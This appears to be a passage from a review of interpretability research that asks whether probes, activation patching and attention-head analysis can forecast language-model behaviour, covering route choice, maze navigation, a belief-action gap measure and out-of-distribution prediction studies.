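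Before recording anything, Sion checked how well a simple rule could find the correct answer from the prompt alone. In all 300 trial prompts, the correct answer was the lowest reward listed. A probe could have scored perfectly by picking out the smallest number, even if the model had followed neither route. Such a probe would also be useless to a forecaster, who could read the number in the prompt.

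Sion therefore changed the target to the second stop on the rejected route, and used pairs of prompts that differed in that route. The model was Gemma-4-31B, which had passed a test of whether it could do the task. The probe identified the stop in both prompts of a pair 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for guessing among the six candidates. A simple predictor that used seven features of the text and the model's answer did so 19.5 per cent of the time.

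A later probe, which used better representations of the candidates, classified 69 per cent of the pairs correctly. But only two stops lay at that distance, one on each route. A predictor that identified the stop on the chosen route and then selected the other was right 82 per cent of the time, so the probe's success was not evidence that the model had represented the rejected route.

Sion then designed pairs of prompts in which elimination would not work. The rejected route had two possible continuations, and the two prompts differed in which one led to a reward. The probe picked the right continuation 52.1 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The same method can read some information about routes, since it identified the first stop on the chosen route among 12 candidates 89 per cent of the time. When the rules that differed came before the candidates' names in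 the prompt, accuracy on the rejected route rose to 70 per cent. Sion rightly does not conclude that the model never represents the rejected route, since another probe might find what this one missed.

### Maps and plans in a maze

Arghal and colleagues tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in mazes. It performed equally well in rotated and reflected mazes, but it tended to pick up keys it didn't need, and its behaviour alone did not explain why. In one maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, when we would expect about half if the key did not affect its choice of route.

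The researchers then used probes to look for a map of the maze in the model's activations. They gave each probe the activations and the coordinates of a cell, and trained it to classify the cell as a wall, the agent, the goal or empty. A linear probe correctly classified about 39 per cent of cells, and a small neural network about 70 per cent. The neural network's maps usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but often missed walls. Its success is harder to interpret because a more powerful probe can work out more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

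On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available according to the decoded map, compared with about 87 per cent according to the real maze. A forecaster who expected the model to take the shortest route would therefore have had no reason to use the decoded map instead of the real maze.

The decoded maps were more useful for understanding mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 per cent would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests the model often had its own location or the goal's location wrong, rather than heading for something else. However, random errors in a map would also make some wrong moves look right, so the figure supports this explanation only to the extent that it exceeds what random errors would produce. The maps also can't explain why the model pursued keys, because the probes had no category for a key.

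Arghal and colleagues used another probe to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent from activations recorded afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent after it. They suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the maze to selecting the next move.

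A forecaster might not need this probe either. In mazes with no loops, exactly one move is best, and the model made that move 66.6 per cent of the time. A forecaster who worked out the route and predicted the best move would therefore do about as well in those mazes as the probe, although the probe's figure covers mazes of every kind.

The researchers also patched in activations from mazes where they had moved the agent or the goal. This changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once. Patching a single layer had no effect, even at the points where the probes had decoded the map.

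### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues put a number on how far the same language model's moves depart from what it seems to believe and value. They studied 3,194 decisions from 200 runs through a maze with a key and a locked door. A *state* is the agent's position together with whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Probes gave the probability q(s) that the model seemed to assign to each state s. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the value g(s) of each state from the model's moves. If T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to from s, the expected value of the move is

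V(a) = Σ q(s) × g(T(s, a)).

The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model made:

R = max V(a′) − V(a),

where a′ ranges over all four moves. If the model makes the best move by its own apparent beliefs and values, the gap is zero.

Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the model represents its location as cell A and 0.2 that it represents it as cell B. Going up leads to a state worth 5 from A and 0 from B, going right leads to one worth 2 from A and 4 from B, and the other moves are worse. Under these probabilities, going up has an expected value of 4 and going right has one of 2.4. If the model goes right, the expected value of its move is 1.6 below that of the best move.

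An agent may also lose some value through uncertainty. If it knew which cell it was in, it would go up from A and right from B, for an expected value of 4.8. That is 0.8 more than the best move yields without this knowledge. The total expected loss, 2.4 here, is the gap plus the value of knowing the cell.

Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities twice, first when they forced the model to move immediately and then when it had reasoned in words:

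| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs and values better, although the beliefs had become less precise. For states absent from the probe's training data, the probe identified the exact position 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's actions more consistent without making its beliefs about its position more precise.

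The smaller gap may partly result from the blur, though. In the example, suppose the probabilities change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each. Going up is now worth 2.5 and going right is worth 3, so the gap for going right falls from 1.6 to zero. The value of knowing the true state rises from 0.8 to 1.5, and the total loss falls from 2.4 to 1.5. All three quantities change in the same direction as in the table, even though the model makes the same move in both cases.

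The researchers also inferred the values from the model's own choices, so the values are less independent of behaviour than the name "belief-action gap" suggests. If the model's moves don't fit the values, the model may be failing to act on them, or the inferred values may be wrong. The second possibility is serious because the fitted values predicted fewer than half of the held-out moves, even after reasoning. Before reasoning, they did little better than guessing. The model's moves favoured some directions at that stage, so always predicting the most common direction would also have beaten guessing. The researchers fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, and a better fit after reasoning could itself make the gap smaller.

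A separate experiment in a four-room maze suggests that the activations contained information the model did not act on. When Okcu and colleagues fitted values to the model's own moves, the values predicted 45.4 per cent of the moves left out of the fitting. When they fitted values to the best moves instead, using the same activations and procedure, accuracy rose to 96.0 per cent. This increase doesn't show that the model had worked out the best route, because if the activations identify the agent's position, the fitting procedure can learn from the best moves which positions are good.

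The clearest examples of unused information came from questioning the model. In three cases where it walked into a wall, researchers asked whether the way was blocked, and it correctly answered that it was. But they had to ask in a separate run, so the model may not have computed this when it chose its move.

### Changing the words and changing the activations

A forecaster can follow GPT-OSS-20B's decision without a probe by interrupting its reasoning and making it choose. Okcu and colleagues did this repeatedly for 1,276 decisions. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 0.35 to the move it finally made, and in the last quarter it gave 0.92. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. But even when the model gave one move a probability above 0.9, it later switched in 8.9 per cent of cases.

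To test whether the words of the reasoning affect the choice, the researchers combined the description of one situation with part of the reasoning from another, in which the model had made a different move. On average, the model gave the move that matched the inserted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move in the described situation a probability of 0.13 to 0.17. One sentence claiming that the second-favourite move was correct usually changed the model's preference. It did so every time when the move the model went on to make had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 per cent of cases.

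Changing the activations had much less effect. The researchers changed those at the end of the partial reasoning, from which a probe could predict how settled the model's choice was. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, as often as a random push of the same size. Replacing all of one layer's activations at that point with those from another decision produced the other decision's move 20.8 per cent of the time.

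The comparison isn't quite even, because new words change the activations in every layer, while these edits changed only one layer at a time. Also, a probe that reads how decided the model is may not show where to change which move it favours. Okcu and colleagues accept that other edits might work. The written reasoning strongly affected the choice and was easy to read, which is what matters in practice to a forecaster.

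Information can help with forecasts even when it doesn't seem to drive each decision. Okcu and colleagues asked a model about walls, the key and the door as it reasoned. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but the accuracy of its reports changed at the same moment only 14 times. Adding the reports to a method for predicting when the model was about to abandon a good move still raised the method's score from 0.273 to 0.334. Random warnings would score 0.066.

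### Forecasting behaviour on unseen data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's internals can predict what it will do with new inputs. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. One possible rule is to accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A stricter rule also requires the brackets to be properly nested, so that "(())" is valid and "))((" is not. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the networks could classify them all correctly by either rule. The researchers then tested the networks on strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested.

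Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule each network would follow by examining its *attention heads*, the components that set how much weight each earlier position in the string receives. In some networks, a head's weights separated the positions where too many brackets had closed from the other positions. They looked for such heads using only strings of the same kind as those used in training, and predicted that networks with one would follow the nesting rule.

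Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But the method missed about a third of the networks that followed the nesting rule. Some forecasts could also be wrong because the true rule was not on the list. Eighteen single-layer networks followed neither rule on the new strings but instead judged them by their first symbol, although they had classified at least 99 per cent of ordinary strings correctly.

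The researchers compared the attention heads with a baseline that used only three training settings, such as the number of layers. They also tried a random forest using general statistics about attention. The scores below give the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen network that learned nesting above a randomly chosen one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | New networks with familiar settings | New networks with unfamiliar settings |
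|---|---|---|
| Presence of a nesting-related head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Random forest using attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With familiar settings, information about how the engineers had trained the network was a better predictor than the internals. With unfamiliar settings, the training information was almost useless, while the internals still helped. As with the lotteries, the method that predicted best in familiar cases did worst in new ones. However, the test with unfamiliar settings covered only six combinations.

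Li and colleagues also tested whether the heads produced the behaviour they predicted. They forced every head to give equal weight to all earlier positions, which removed the patterns. Networks with one type of nesting-related head then followed the nesting rule less, as expected if the head helped to apply it. Networks with another type followed the rule more, so those heads had been reducing use of the rule even though their presence predicted it. In a second experiment, with 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, a similar kind of head predicted use of the rule on new sentences, but disabling it made almost no difference.

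An intervention's effect on familiar inputs was also a poor guide to its effect on new ones. Removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by an average of only 0.6 per cent but had large effects on the new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated. A researcher who tested a head only on ordinary strings might have concluded that it did nothing.

Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, meaning that they care whether an internal pattern predicts behaviour, not whether it describes the mechanism behind it. A behaviourist could accept this use of internal evidence. But the approach worked because they had trained hundreds of similar networks and already knew which rules to look for. They acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for real-world models.

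Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, give causes a larger role. They predicted whether a language model would still answer correctly when the prompt changed, for example when a question about whether a price falls within a range used liras instead of dollars. One of their methods uses activations that earlier interventions have shown to carry a key step of the calculation. It copies them from the new prompt into runs on prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the copied activations reliably lead to the answer the model gave to the new prompt, the method predicts that this answer is right.

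Across five tasks, this method improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or ordinary probes. The two studies are compatible because they made different forecasts. Li and colleagues predicted which of many networks had learned a rule, and a pattern that regularly accompanies the rule can be enough to predict this. Huang and colleagues predicted which new prompts would make one model fail, so it helped to check whether the mechanism behind its correct answers was still working. To use their method to predict a model's choice between two tasks, a forecaster would first need to identify the mechanism that produces the choice.
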